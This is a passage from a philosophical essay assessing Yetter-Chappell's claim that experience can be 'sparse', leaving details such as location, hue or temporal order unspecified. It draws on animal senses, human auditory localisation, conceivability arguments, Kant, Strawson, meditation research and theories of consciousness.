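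The extensional view fits Yetter-Chappell's position least well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, an experience of change on this view is made up of briefer experiences, and the relations between them help to explain what we experience. If the flash seems to come first because the experience of the flash comes first, then two events can't seem to happen at different times without seeming to come in some order, because the experience of one comes before the experience of the other.

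This argument needs more than the claim that experiences last for a while and have parts. Chuard (2023), in *Experiential parts*, discusses a simple definition on which any experience that fills a stretch of time has parts in each shorter stretch it fills. A retentionalist could accept that an experience has parts in this sense but deny that the order of the parts is the order we experience.

Grush argues against the extensional view, at least for short times, using an illusion of motion. A light flashes on the left of a screen, and about 100 ms later another flashes on the right. People see one light move smoothly across the middle, where there was no light. But the brain has no information that the light should move to the right until it receives the second flash. If people experience the light in the middle before they experience it on the right, the brain seems to have filled in the middle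 before it had the information to do so. Grush proposes that the brain first represents an empty screen and then replaces this with a representation of the whole movement, including the earlier part. The brain would then represent the order we experience, and that order could differ from the order in which it produced the experiences.

An extensionalist can answer that experience lags slightly behind the world. If the brain waits for the second flash before producing any experience of the movement, it can produce the left, middle and right parts in the correct order. Grush's argument is therefore inconclusive. He also allows that his theory might hold for short times and the extensional view for longer ones. A mind could then experience two clicks without a definite order, but it couldn't experience a whole tennis match that way.

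## Whether what we cannot imagine can still be experienced

It is hard to imagine hearing two clicks in no order, and harder to imagine seeing a scene with no definite layout. If you try to picture a tree, a cloud and some flowers that all seem to be in space but not anywhere in particular, the tree turns up on the left, say, or in the middle. Making it hazy just gives you a haze on the left, and if you let it drift about, it still has a place at every moment.

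This feels different from an ordinary weakness of imagination. Nobody can clearly picture Descartes's figure with exactly 1,000 sides, but we can picture one with six, and we know what a better imagination would add. Trying harder to imagine the scene brings us no closer, and we have no idea what getting closer would be like. That can make the limit seem to lie in seeing itself, as if anyone who sees something must see it at some definite place.

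Yetter-Chappell accepts that we can't imagine such a scene. But she thinks other creatures could use the same reasoning to wrongly conclude that some of our everyday experiences are impossible.

### The philosopher dog

Dogs smell in stereo, because their brains keep track of which nostril an odour reached. Yetter-Chappell asks us to imagine a dog that reflects on its own experiences. Everything it smells seems to have a location, so it finds it inconceivable that any creature could smell a thing without smelling where it is. The dog would be wrong, because people do this whenever they smell roses or fresh bread. At most, she says, a smell seems to us to be "here".

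The facts about dogs broadly support her. *When the Nose Doesn't Know* (Jenkins, DeChant and Perry, 2018) reports that a sniffing dog takes four to seven short breaths a second. Each nostril draws in its own sample of air from within about 1 cm, and comparing the two samples, known as stereo smell, helps the dog find the source. *The PROUST hypothesis* cites several studies in which stereo smell made judgments of direction more accurate.

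Comparing nostrils may help mainly at close range, though. *Mouse Navigation Strategies for Odor Source Localization* describes a model of a searching mouse in which this comparison pointed the mouse towards the source only where the odour's strength changed a lot over a short distance, as it does near the source. Further away, an animal can move and compare one sniff with the next. A dog may therefore often learn where a smell comes from by searching, rather than from how any single sniff feels.

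People also get more spatial information from smell than Yetter-Chappell's contrast suggests. *Memory effects of visual and olfactory landmark information in human wayfinding* describes an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two thirds of the participants could follow a scent trail on their hands and knees by smell alone. They improved with practice, and their nostrils, like a dog's, sampled different regions of air. Wu and colleagues found that a difference in odour between the nostrils biased the direction in which people felt they were moving. In *Olfactory Orientation and Navigation in Humans*, Jacobs, Arter and colleagues (2015) led people to a random spot in a room containing two odours, disorientated them, and asked them to return to it. When participants could use only smell, they did better than chance, and better than they did without smell, sight or hearing.

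None of this shows that smells seem to us to have places. Wu and colleagues describe the guidance as subconscious, and people's sense of which way they were moving changed, not their sense of where an odour was. In the room with two odours, people could have remembered how strong each odour was at the spot. Two strengths can help to fix a position, much as two coordinates do, even if neither odour seems to come from anywhere. So Yetter-Chappell can keep her claim about human smell. Real dogs' brains might likewise use the difference between nostrils to steer without any smell seeming to be on the left, but her argument needs only a possible dog.

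The dog argument has a more serious limitation, which she recognises. Our sense of smell may not represent space at all. Her anxiety doesn't represent space either, and nobody would say that it has an unspecified location. If smells are like this, the argument shows that a sense can fail to represent location altogether, which the dog would find astonishing. It doesn't show that something can seem to be somewhere without seeming to be at any exact place, which is what we failed to imagine about the tree.

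### The philosopher owl

Hearing is a better comparison because sounds do seem to come from somewhere. Yetter-Chappell's example is a jackhammer on your left and a crying baby on your right. You hear a rough direction for each, but your experience doesn't settle how far apart they are, whether one is higher, or whether one is further forward. A barn owl's ears are positioned asymmetrically, and its brain compares the timing and intensity of the sound at each ear to build a three-dimensional map. Yetter-Chappell reports that the owl can locate a sound to within 2 or 3 degrees. An owl philosopher might therefore insist that every crying baby is at an exact place, and that any experience of the crying must include that place.

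Human hearing is better than this contrast implies. Carlini, Bordeau and Ambard (2024), in *Auditory localization*, bring together the main measurements:

| Task | Human performance |
|---|---|
| Judging left–right direction, sound straight ahead | Within 1–2° at best |
| Judging height, sound straight ahead | Within 3–4° at best |
| Judging left–right direction, sound directly to one side | Errors of up to about 20° |
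| Judging height, sound well above or below | Errors of up to about 30° |
| Telling apart two sounds played together, straight ahead | 4–10° between them |

People locate sounds straight ahead about as accurately as the owl does. At ten metres, an error of 2° misplaces a sound by about 35 cm, and an error of 20° misplaces it by about 3.5 metres. People judge distance less accurately than direction, and some are much worse at it than others.

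Comparing how we hear sounds in front of us with how we hear sounds to our sides may therefore be more useful than comparing people with owls. It also makes the owl's mistake less believable. Real owls presumably locate some sounds less well than others too, so a reflective owl could think of human hearing as like its own when it locates sounds poorly. It would then have less reason than we have to call the other creature's experience inconceivable.

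As with the spinning angle, large errors alone don't show that an experience is sparse. How hearing works is better evidence. People judge left and right mainly from differences between the ears, and they can detect differences of about 10 millionths of a second in arrival time or 1 decibel in level. But a sound 30° to the right of straight ahead produces almost the same differences as one 30° to the right of straight behind. So do sounds from a ring of directions that passes through both, above and below head level.

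People narrow down the ring largely by using the way the outer ear changes the mix of frequencies in a sound, which works best for high frequencies. Suppose you hold your head still and hear a low hum on your right. Your brain may get a good estimate of how far to the right it is but very little information about whether it is above or below you, in front or behind. Because the ring is continuous, the hum could seem to come from somewhere on it without seeming to come from any particular point. The brain might instead pick a point, as it sometimes supplies a colour at the edge of the visual field. But Yetter-Chappell says she can hear a sound loud and clear and to her right without its seeming to come from any specific place there, and many people would probably say the same.

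### Whether vision is different

Someone could accept all this about hearing and still object that vision is spatial in a way that hearing is not. A baby's cry and a jackhammer differ in pitch and rhythm, so you can tell that there are two sounds without knowing where they are. Two identical red dots on a wall differ only in place. If neither dot seemed to have any place, it's hard to see what would make the experience one of two dots. Colour also seems to need an area to fill. Even in a thick red fog, with no edges or objects, the red seems spread out in front of you. Sound seems less dependent on space, and the philosopher P. F. Strawson asked whether a world of pure sound would contain space.

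These are good reasons to doubt that anything much like human vision could be non-spatial. Yetter-Chappell suggests that a creature might have visual experiences that are "totally silent on spatial relationships" and register only whether a colour is present. Whether a colour can appear without being spread over anything matters more than whether we call this vision. The example of the dog doesn't help us answer that question, because the smell of bread never seemed to have a surface or an outline.

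The objection is much weaker against vision that is only imprecise about place. Two red dots could seem to be between 5 and 10 degrees apart without either seeming to be at an exact spot, and that separation would be enough to make them two dots rather than one. A red patch could fill an area of roughly some size without having an exact outline. Hearing presents directions but seems to leave them partly open, so a sense can be spatial without specifying exact places. The owl therefore supports the possibility of scenes in which, as Yetter-Chappell puts it, the cloud is "sort of up-ish" and the tree is "right-ish", but it gives much less support to a scene in which nothing has even a rough place.

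### Nagel's bat

Yetter-Chappell's confidence about alien experience may seem to conflict with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel chose bats because they find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries, which is unlike any human sense. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, but by imagining that he had webbed arms and hung upside down in an attic, he could learn only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He thought the difficulty was that every experience is essentially connected with "a single point of view", which an objective theory seems bound to abandon.

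Yetter-Chappell accepts that this limit applies to the quality of an experience, but not to its structure. Someone blind from birth can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, and that colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, without learning how orange looks. In the same way, she thinks, we could learn that a creature's experience leaves some details open without learning what that experience feels like.

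Nagel's own view was closer to hers than his reputation suggests. His essay proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures unable to have them could understand, and he thought structural features of experience might be the easiest to describe this way. Much later, in *Objective bat phenomenology*, he complained that Ristau, who had reviewed research on animal minds, misrepresented him as denying that we can learn anything at all about a bat's experience. He said the discoveries Ristau described were just the kind he had envisioned.

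But sparseness is a hard kind of structure to discover from outside. We can measure which sounds an owl tells apart and how far it misses a hidden mouse. An owl that is usually off by 2 degrees might hear each sound at an exact point, though often the wrong one, or it might hear each sound as coming from somewhere within a small region. Its behaviour could be the same in either case. So even a good map of which sounds seem alike to an owl might not show whether any of them seems to have an exact place. We would also need to know how the owl's brain states relate to its experience, a problem Yetter-Chappell already faces with human colour vision.

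### When failing to imagine something is evidence

Philosophers who write about imagination and possibility have mostly asked what follows when we succeed in imagining something. According to Stephen Yablo's test, as summarised in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, you are justified in judging that something is possible if you can imagine a world that you take to make it true. The test doesn't cover cases where you can't imagine such a world. The objector needs a separate, much less plausible principle to conclude that something is impossible because we can't imagine it.

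David Chalmers, who defends a close link between what is conceivable and what is possible, describes hypothetical creatures whose colour experience has twelve dimensions instead of our three. We may be unable to form any real conception of their colours because we lack the necessary experiences. But we can't rule these creatures out by reasoning alone, and they could presumably conceive of their own colours easily.

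Failing to imagine something can still be evidence that it is impossible, and the evidence is stronger the more likely you would be to succeed if it were possible. Suppose you start out thinking an experience is as likely to be possible as not. If you would manage to imagine it nine times out of ten if it were possible, and never if it weren't, then failing should raise your confidence that it is impossible from 50% to about 91%. But if you have the wrong kind of mind for it and would succeed only one time in a hundred even if it were possible, failing should raise your confidence only to about 50.3%. The dog and the owl are best understood as reasons to think we are in the second situation, so they weaken the evidence against sparse scenes without providing much evidence for them.

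Thomas Metzinger gives a more general reason to expect such failures. In *Splendor and misery of self-models* (2018), an interview with Jakub Limanowski and Raphaël Millière, he distinguishes logically possible worlds from "phenomenally possible worlds", which a certain class of systems can simulate in experience. What a system can simulate depends on its functional architecture, roughly how its parts work together, so a world might be phenomenally possible for owls but not for us. Metzinger thinks we should be very careful with our intuitions about what is possible, because our brains did not evolve to help us discover general truths about it. His interviewers quote Daniel Dennett's name for this error, "Philosophers' Syndrome", which is "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

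This fits the failure with the tree quite well. If we picture things using much of the machinery we see with, and that machinery registers things by where they are, then whatever we picture will appear somewhere. We would fail whether or not another kind of mind could succeed. Metzinger also points out that certainty is a feeling, and that we can feel we have had an insight without having had one. Our strong sense that a tree must look as if it is in an exact place could be such a feeling.

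Checking whether the imagined tree has a place may itself give it one, just as asking about an imagined man's clothes may add them to the image. To check, you direct your attention to the tree, and in vision we normally direct attention to a place. Metzinger compares the search for the simplest form of self-awareness to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is off, because looking inwards creates a more elaborate experience than the one you hoped to find.

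But Metzinger's caution also applies to Yetter-Chappell, because the hunch that some alien could see a tree nowhere in particular comes from the same evolved brain as the hunch that none could. If architecture limits what we can imagine, different minds may have different limits, but it doesn't follow that any mind's limits are wide enough to include the scene without places. Metzinger was once drawn to a psychology that would cover all possible minds, but he now expects results about consciousness to be preliminary and perhaps to apply only to human beings.

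### Looking for a contradiction

If the description of an experience contained a contradiction, that would show that no mind could have the experience, which our failure to imagine it can't show. The meaning of "triangle" rules out a four-sided triangle for every mind, whatever its senses, so we don't need to try to picture one. If it were contradictory in the same way for a tree to seem to be somewhere but at no exact place, no mind could experience a tree like that, and the example of the owl would be irrelevant.

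Metzinger distinguishes a contradiction, in which a person both has and lacks some property of experience *F* (*F* ∧ ¬*F*), from what he calls phenomenal indeterminacy, in which the person neither has nor lacks it (¬(*F* ∨ ¬*F*)). In standard logic, both are contradictions, because denying "*F* or not *F*" is equivalent to asserting both "not *F*" and "not not *F*". An account of real indeterminacy therefore needs either a different logic or a weaker reading, such as "neither definitely has it nor definitely lacks it".

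Sparse experience avoids this difficulty, at least as Yetter-Chappell describes it. The experience definitely presents the tree as on the right, and for each exact place on the right, it definitely doesn't present the tree as being there. This is contradictory only if we assume that whatever seems to be on the right must seem to be at some exact place there. That assumption is Determinacy applied to location, and the logical objection to sparse colours relied on a similar premise. Anyone who agrees that the low hum seems to be on the right but at no exact place has already rejected Determinacy about location.

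Finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that something is possible, however. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, nobody could show that denying it led to a contradiction, even though the theorem could not have been false. Chalmers calls this kind of conceivability negative because it requires only that we haven't ruled something out. He thinks positive conceivability is a better guide to possibility. It requires imagining a situation in which the claim is true, and any missing details must be possible to fill in without contradiction.

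Positive conceivability doesn't always require a mental picture. Chalmers notes that we can imagine a being that nobody could ever perceive, and we don't do this by picturing what it looks like. So Yetter-Chappell only has to conceive of a creature that experiences a scene without a layout, not picture the scene herself. We can describe how the creature's eyes work, what its brain registers and which arrangements of objects it fails to tell apart. But all of that would also fit a creature that experiences exact places and can't report them, or one that experiences colours with no places at all.

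Peter van Inwagen argues that we can't describe far-fetched possibilities in enough of the relevant detail to pass Yablo's test. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of the test, noting that his argument would also threaten our everyday judgments about what is possible. Even if that defence works, some possibilities are easier to describe than others. If the objects in a scene have only rough places, we can say that the creature sees them somewhat as we hear a hum on our right, and this familiar experience supplies some of the missing detail. We have no familiar experience to help us describe a scene whose objects seem to be in space but don't have even rough places.

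## How far sparseness could go

Yetter-Chappell argues from hearing a sound somewhere to the right to the much sparser experience of seeing a tree nowhere in particular. She relies on a principle she calls More of the Same, which says that wherever there can be some sparseness along a dimension, there is "no principled barrier" to more. If your experience leaves the direction of a cry open across 30 degrees, another creature's could leave it open across 60. She also argues from experiencing events 20 milliseconds apart in no order to experiencing events 20 seconds apart that way, and then to hearing a whole conversation of meaningful words in no order.

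She gives two reasons for the principle. The first is that the limits of our own experience depend on accidents of physiology. Our eyes could easily have had slightly fewer cones at the edge, and our colour experience there would then have been slightly sparser. The second is that any cut-off would be arbitrary. If a mind could leave places open by up to 3 mm but not by 3.01 mm, the difference would need an explanation, and she thinks there couldn't be one, because "there simply aren't arbitrary lines in what's possible".

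The point about cones makes slightly sparser experience likely, but it doesn't show whether a creature with almost no colour information would still experience colour.

Taken literally, the principle is also weaker than it looks, because more sparseness could always be possible even if no experience could leave 90 degrees open. In the series 60, 75, 82.5, 86.25 and so on, each number is larger than the last, but none reaches 90. Yetter-Chappell can reply that a ceiling of 90 degrees would be as arbitrary as one of 3 mm. The important claim is then that any limit on sparseness must have an explanation, and some limits might have one.

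### Around the hue circle

On the colour wheel in most drawing programs, red is at 0°, orange at 30°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and cyan at 180°. An exact hue is a point on the circle, and an experience that doesn't specify an exact hue covers an arc. Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* builds a general theory on this idea, representing every experienced quality as a region in a space rather than a point.

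He proposes measuring how finely a creature discriminates by the largest number of its regions that fit into the space without overlapping. The table applies this measure to creatures whose experiences always leave the same amount of hue open.

| Hue left open | An arc starting at red | Hues that could all look clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | Red to orange | 12 |
| 60° | Red to yellow | 6 |
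| 180° | Red, through yellow and green, to cyan | 2 |
| 360° | Every hue | 1 |

Beyond 180°, any two arcs overlap, so no two things would look clearly different in hue. They could still look different in a weaker sense, because Lee counts an arc centred on red and an arc centred on green as different experiences. At 360°, everything would look the same in hue, because there is only one way to leave the whole circle open.

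The last step is therefore unlike the others, because going to 360° removes every difference between hues, while going from 30° to 60° removes only some. Triangles have a similar limit, which nobody thinks is arbitrary. You can widen one angle of a triangle from 60° to 100° or 179°, but at 180° the three corners are in a straight line and there is no triangle left.

### Coloured, grey or neither

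At 360°, a thing is supposed to look coloured without having any hue, which sounds a lot like looking grey. To see the difference, we can arrange colours on a disc, ignoring brightness, with hues around the rim, grey at the centre and saturation increasing outwards. Grey is a single point with no hue to leave open, whereas an experience at 360° leaves the hue open.

An experience could leave hue completely open in two ways. Something might look vivid but no particular hue, so that the experience covers a ring of the colour disc around grey, but not grey itself. Or the experience might leave saturation open too, so that it covers the whole disc, including grey, and leaves open whether the thing has any hue at all. Yetter-Chappell insists that her water bottle doesn't look grey, so a more extreme version of her example would be the ring.

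Lee has a formula for how alike two experiences are in quality, based on the average distance between their regions. If the disc has a radius of 1, the whole disc is 0.67 from grey and 1.13 from any fully vivid hue. A thin ring at the rim is 1 from grey and 1.27 from any fully vivid hue. Both of these hueless experiences would therefore be closer in quality to grey than to any vivid colour, but Lee also compares experiences by how precise they are, and on that measure both are very different from grey. Their closeness in quality may be why it's tempting to think they are just grey. These comparisons don't show that the experiences are possible, and Lee leaves open whether any experience could cover an entire space of qualities, as seeing something as "merely colored" would.

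A completely open hue is harder to distinguish from no experience of hue. Imagine two creatures that can only tell light from dark. One has no experience of hue, and the other always experiences hue with the whole hue circle open. They would behave identically, and everything would look the same in hue to the second creature, so it's difficult to say what its experience of hue would amount to.

The idea makes more sense if hue plays some other part in the creature's experience. For example, it might see exact hues when it looks straight at things and leave hue completely open at the edge of its visual field. Or two patches might look a quarter of the hue circle apart without either looking any particular hue, much as a triangle's side could look straight even if its corner doesn't appear in an exact place. Two sounds could also seem to come from directions 40° apart without either seeming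 to come from any particular direction. This would give some meaning to the idea of being "somewhere in space, but nowhere in particular".

A mind can plausibly leave a dimension such as hue completely open on some occasions, or leave it open for individual things while specifying how they are related. A mind that always left hue open in every respect would probably just lack hue. If so, More of the Same has a limit here that we can explain.

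### A limit halfway around

Limits that aren't arbitrary can also occur in the middle of a scale. Lee points out that some regions of a quality space may not correspond to any possible experience, and he describes three rules that might determine which ones do:

- **Connectivity:** the region must be in one piece. This excludes an experience of something as crimson or aquamarine but nothing in between.
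- **Convexity:** if the region contains two colours, it must contain every colour on the straight line between them.
- **Uniformity:** the region must extend equally far in every direction from its centre.

Lee doesn't endorse any of them. He notes that Uniformity may be too strict, because it excludes experiences that are precise about hue but not about brightness. Uniformity would also be a problem for Yetter-Chappell's example of a bottle that looks clearly light but whose hue is completely unspecified in the experience.

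Convexity excludes the ring because the straight line from vivid red to vivid cyan passes through grey. Any region that obeys Convexity and leaves out grey must fit within half of the hue circle. If Convexity holds, a creature could see something as definitely not grey while leaving 170° of hue open, but not while leaving 190° open. Without this explanation, the limit would seem as arbitrary as allowing 3 mm but not 3.01 mm.

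There is no strong reason to accept Convexity, so the limit at 180° is only a possibility. Convexity is attractive because it prevents an experience from being a mere list of colours that have little in common. But Connectivity already excludes the worst lists, and it allows the ring. Vivid colours also share a vividness that grey lacks. Stazicker defends determinables by pointing to the resemblance between the things that have them, and by that standard "vivid" seems as unified as "red".

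Still, the example weakens Yetter-Chappell's argument. She infers that there is no limit because any cut-off looks arbitrary, but a cut-off can look arbitrary until we understand the structure behind it. If you count all the groups you can form from the people in a room, including groups of one, you might get 3, 7 or 15, but never 10. This seems odd until you know that each extra person doubles the number of groups and adds one.

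### The resemblance to a heap

More of the Same may remind readers of the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, so repeating this apparently shows that a single grain is a heap, which is false. Similarly, if an experience can leave 30° of hue open, it seems it could leave 31° open, and so on around the hue circle.

The comparison with the sorites isn't quite fair, because the sorites works only if the term is vague, as "heap" is, and philosophers don't usually think "possible" is vague in the same way. Yetter-Chappell also has a reason for each step besides its small size, since she thinks stopping anywhere would be arbitrary.

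But other words in her conclusions are vague, including "coloured", "visual" and "in space". We can imagine a series of experiences in which the first is of red and leaves one degree of hue open, and each later one leaves open one degree more. No single step obviously takes us from an experience of red to something else, but once the range extends to green, the experience clearly isn't one of red. Every experience in the series might be possible, even though the last ones are of a different kind from the first. In the same way, an experience might leave more and more open about where a tree is until it is no longer an experience of a tree in space.

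If you hear "dog", "bites" and "man" in no order, you don't hear whether the dog or the man does the biting. A creature might be able to experience many words this way, but it would be hearing a collection of words rather than following a conversation. More of the Same may therefore present a possible experience without showing that it fits Yetter-Chappell's description of a conversation without an order.

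### Three meanings of "possible"

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally possible if the laws of nature allow it. Philosophers usually place metaphysical possibility between these, as what could have been the case even under different laws. For example, the sentence "water is not H₂O" contains no contradiction, but many philosophers agree with Saul Kripke that water couldn't have been anything else.

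Yetter-Chappell's claim about arbitrary lines doesn't hold for what is possible under the laws of nature, because those laws can set arbitrary limits. No signal can travel faster than 299,792,458 metres per second, and as far as anyone knows there is no deeper reason why the limit isn't slightly higher. The laws that connect brains with experience, if there are any, might contain similar thresholds. Perhaps a brain that registers less than a certain amount about colour produces no colour experience at all. Eyes and brains vary so much that we can reasonably expect creatures with somewhat sparser experience than ours to be possible in our universe, but her argument doesn't show that creatures with extremely sparse experience are.

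Logical possibility hardly needs the principle. Unless we assume Determinacy, there is no more contradiction in leaving 350° open than in leaving 30° open.

Her argument is best read as about metaphysical possibility, since she only claims that some possible mind could have these experiences. It would be strange if the most basic limits on what could exist ruled out leaving 3.01 mm open. So one version of the principle survives. If some sparseness is metaphysically possible, we should presume that more is too, unless we find a reason for a limit, such as the end of a scale or the loss of whatever made the experience one of colour or space.

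This version gives good support to the possibility of doubling the range of directions from which a cry might seem to come. It gives much less support to the possibility of a scene with no places at all, because that is the end of the scale. It also needs an initial example of sparseness to extend, and More of the Same has none for colour if her bottle has an exact colour that she can't identify.

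### Kant on space and time

Even if experience can be very sparse, there might be some features that every experience must have. Immanuel Kant is the best-known defender of such a view. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that space and time are conditions of our experience rather than things we learn about from it. Space is the form in which we perceive things as outside us, and time is the form in which we are aware of anything, including our own thoughts and feelings. One of his arguments is that we can imagine empty space but can't imagine there being no space.

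Kant's claim doesn't rule out Yetter-Chappell's tree, because he limited it to human beings. He thought that we can't judge whether other thinking beings perceive things under the same conditions as we do. In the second edition he allowed that all finite thinkers might have to share these conditions, but he didn't claim to know this. Yetter-Chappell could therefore accept what Kant says about us and still hold that other minds can have experiences without a layout.

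It's also unclear how exact experience would have to be on Kant's view. Something could appear in space without appearing at an exact point, as when a hum seems to come from somewhere to the right. His account of sensation is harder to reconcile with sparseness. He held that every sensation has a degree of intensity, which can always be lower without reaching zero. If this means an exact degree, then an experience of red could be indefinite in hue but not in intensity. But since the degree can always be lower, his account sets no minimum intensity for a sensation.

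### Strawson's world of sound

P. F. Strawson tested part of Kant's view in *Individuals* (1959) by imagining a mind that has only ever heard sounds. He thought hearing alone would give this mind no idea of space, because we learn to locate sounds with the help of our other senses. He then asked whether such a mind could think of a sound as continuing to exist when nobody hears it. We can think of a piano as still being in the next room, but this mind has no idea of a place where an unheard sound could be.

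He proposed a substitute. Suppose the mind always hears a whistle, which he called the master-sound, and the whistle's pitch slides up and down. At a certain pitch, the mind also hears a particular tune. The tune fades as the whistle moves away from that pitch, and when the whistle returns, the mind hears the tune again, further along. The mind could then think of the tune as having continued "at" that pitch while it was unheard, so pitches would work somewhat like places.

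Strawson allows the mind in his example to have experiences from the beginning, even though it has no space. The mind needs space, or something like it, to think of a world that exists independently of it. Thinking of such a world requires more than having experiences, so his example gives no reason to think that every experience must be spatial.

A mind that heard the whistle's pitch only to within a third of its range could still tell about three places apart. If it heard the whistle with no particular pitch, it could not tell one tune that had continued elsewhere from two similar tunes in different places. It would still hear music, but it could no longer think of the music as part of a world. Experience this sparse about place might be possible, but a mind that had it would lose any sense that what it experiences is really out there.

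### Minimal phenomenal experience

Some meditators report experiences that seem to lack space, time and almost everything else. Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, uses these reports to look for the simplest form of consciousness. He takes sixteen descriptions of "pure awareness" and proposes six features that such experiences tend to have:

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
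| Wakefulness | The person feels alert, without being alert to anything in particular |
| Low complexity | There are no thoughts, and in the purest cases no sensations or emotions |
| Self-luminosity | Awareness seems to reveal itself, which people often describe as a kind of light |
| Introspective availability | The person can sometimes attend to the state |
| Epistemicity | The state feels like knowing something |
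| Transparency or opacity | The person may or may not notice that the mind is producing the experience |

An experience needs enough of the six features, but not all of them. Metzinger also doubts that there has to be a single simplest experience. He suggests that if human experience can vary along a million dimensions, five different kinds of state might each involve only three of them.

One of the meditators describes deep relaxation without thoughts, feelings, weight or temperature. "There is no notion of time or space," the meditator adds, "but my mind is fully awake". Another describes periods of silence, several times a week, in which they are unaware of where they are or of time passing. Meditators often call the state "unbounded". Metzinger thinks this means only that there is no edge with something beyond it that they could attend to, and he warns against taking it to mean that they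 experience an infinite space.

If these reports are accurate, humans can have experiences without space or time, and Kant was wrong even about us. But this is hard to establish. The MPE Network's *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Project*, the website of a research group that Metzinger directs, lists the claim that consciousness doesn't require time or a location in space as a background assumption, not a finding.

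In 2021, Alex Gamma and Metzinger published results from a 92-question survey on pure awareness, with about 1,400 usable responses from meditators. They needed twelve factors to summarise the answers, including luminosity, peace and silence, and sensory perception of the body and space, and these accounted for only 44% of the variation. We would expect much less variety if everyone had been describing the same empty state, but some people may have been describing states that were only partly empty.

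### Whether the empty states are empty

In *Evidence synthesis indicates contentless experiences in meditation are neither truly contentless nor identical*, Woods, Windt and Carter (2022) compared the states that three meditation traditions aim for. In Shamatha, a Tibetan Buddhist practice, meditators focus on an object for a long time and eventually let go of the object. In Transcendental Meditation, they silently repeat a mantra until it falls away. In Stillness Meditation, which an Australian psychiatrist developed to treat anxiety and pain, they sit and stop trying to do anything.

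Woods and colleagues reviewed 135 texts by eight experts and found 65 features of these states. The experts agree that the states contain no thoughts, images or memories. But they also describe wakefulness, calm, joy, freedom and a feeling of naturalness, all of which contribute to what the experience is like. The researchers conclude that many of these states, and perhaps most, are not really contentless.

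They also found that attention is much more stable and vivid in Shamatha than in the other two traditions, and that the shallower states in Stillness Meditation can include very dull sensations. The texts are too vague to show whether the traditions agree about most of the other features, so the evidence that the states differ covers fewer features than the list of 65 might suggest.

The findings about space and time are especially relevant to Kant. Experts in all three traditions call the state timeless, but Woods and colleagues note that it could still have temporal content. Only the experts on Transcendental Meditation report no sense of space. Those on Shamatha and Stillness Meditation mention spaciousness, which is different from having no sense of space.

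Memory is a further difficulty. According to experts in all three traditions, meditators recognise the state only when they come out of it. One expert on Transcendental Meditation mentions people whose awareness disappears completely until they find that twenty minutes have passed. Woods and colleagues don't count this as reaching the intended state, since the person seems to have been unconscious. But someone who remembers nothing from the twenty minutes may find it hard to tell whether they were aware of nothing in particular, were aware of something they have forgotten, or weren't aware at all.

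### Having little content and leaving details open

Even a completely successful case of pure awareness wouldn't be an example of sparse experience, because sparseness depends on how much detail an experience leaves open, not on how little it contains. If a cloudless sky fills your whole visual field, you see very little, but the blue might be an exact shade all the way across. Seeing a crowded market would be a sparse experience, despite having a great deal in it, if a thousand things looked coloured and none of them looked any exact colour.

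The more an experience leaves open, the fewer possibilities it rules out. An experience that left everything open would rule out nothing, and it's natural to doubt whether it would still be an experience. A truly contentless state of awareness would help answer this doubt by showing that someone can be conscious without experiencing anything specific. But the doubt remains if Woods and colleagues are right that most states described as contentless do have content.

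Metzinger doesn't think pure awareness has to be contentless either. He suggests that states people describe as empty may have a very abstract content, and he hypothesizes that in these states the brain represents its own level of alertness. On his account alertness comes in degrees, and a state can represent one simple thing exactly. To be sparse, like an experience of red with no particular shade, the state would have to feel like being awake without feeling like being awake to any particular degree. The meditators Metzinger quotes say that they were fully or completely awake, which sounds like a definite degree.

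## Which minds might have sparser experience

Suppose a system registers only that an object is red and round, and not its shade, size or location. It might have a sparse experience of the object, a fully detailed one, or no experience at all. Theories of consciousness imply different answers because they differ on which features of a mind's architecture determine how detailed its experience is.

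### What three theories predict

Representationalism fits Yetter-Chappell's view best. If what an experience represents determines how it feels, then an experience that represents only red and round has no exact shade, because nothing else could determine one. But a label on a crate can also represent the contents as red and round, and nobody thinks the label has experiences. Representationalists therefore also require, for example, that the representation belong to perception and be available to guide belief and action. It would be easy to build a machine that uses "red, round" to guide what it does, but it's harder to say what would make this perceiving rather than just storing a description.

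According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the mind is aware of being in it. *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness* (Turner 2020) discusses the best-known version, David Rosenthal's, in which this awareness is a thought about the state. A system that merely encoded "red, round" would have no experience. If it also had the right kind of thought that it was seeing something red and round, Rosenthal holds that this thought would be enough for the experience, even if the sensory state it described didn't exist. The thought therefore determines how detailed the experience is, so someone whose eyes registered an exact scarlet could have a sparse experience if the thought specified only red. Everyone agrees that thoughts can leave details out, so Rosenthal's theory allows for sparse experience fairly easily.

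Sam Coleman thinks that the thought quotes the sensory state, much as a sentence can quote a word by containing it. He holds that an empty quotation produces no experience, so the thought alone is not enough. On his version, the experience presumably gets its detail from the quoted state, so it would be sparse only if that state were sparse.

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, describe experiences as made of "distinctions", such as a book and a hand, and relations, such as the hand being on the book. They predict that altering the causal structure should alter the experience even if activity and behaviour stay much the same. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) explains that IIT uses "information" to mean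 the content of experience. Knowing that a machine encodes "red, round" therefore doesn't tell us what it experiences, and two machines with the same code but different wiring could differ completely in what they experience.

| Theory | What fixes the detail | A system that encodes only "red, round" |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | What the perceptual state represents | Has a sparse experience, if the state is conscious |
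| Rosenthal's higher-order theory | The thought about the sensory state | Has no experience without such a thought, and otherwise one as detailed as the thought |
| Coleman's version | The sensory state that the thought quotes | Has a sparse experience if a thought quotes that state |
| IIT | The system's causal structure | Could have any experience or none, depending on its wiring |

### Why space feels extended

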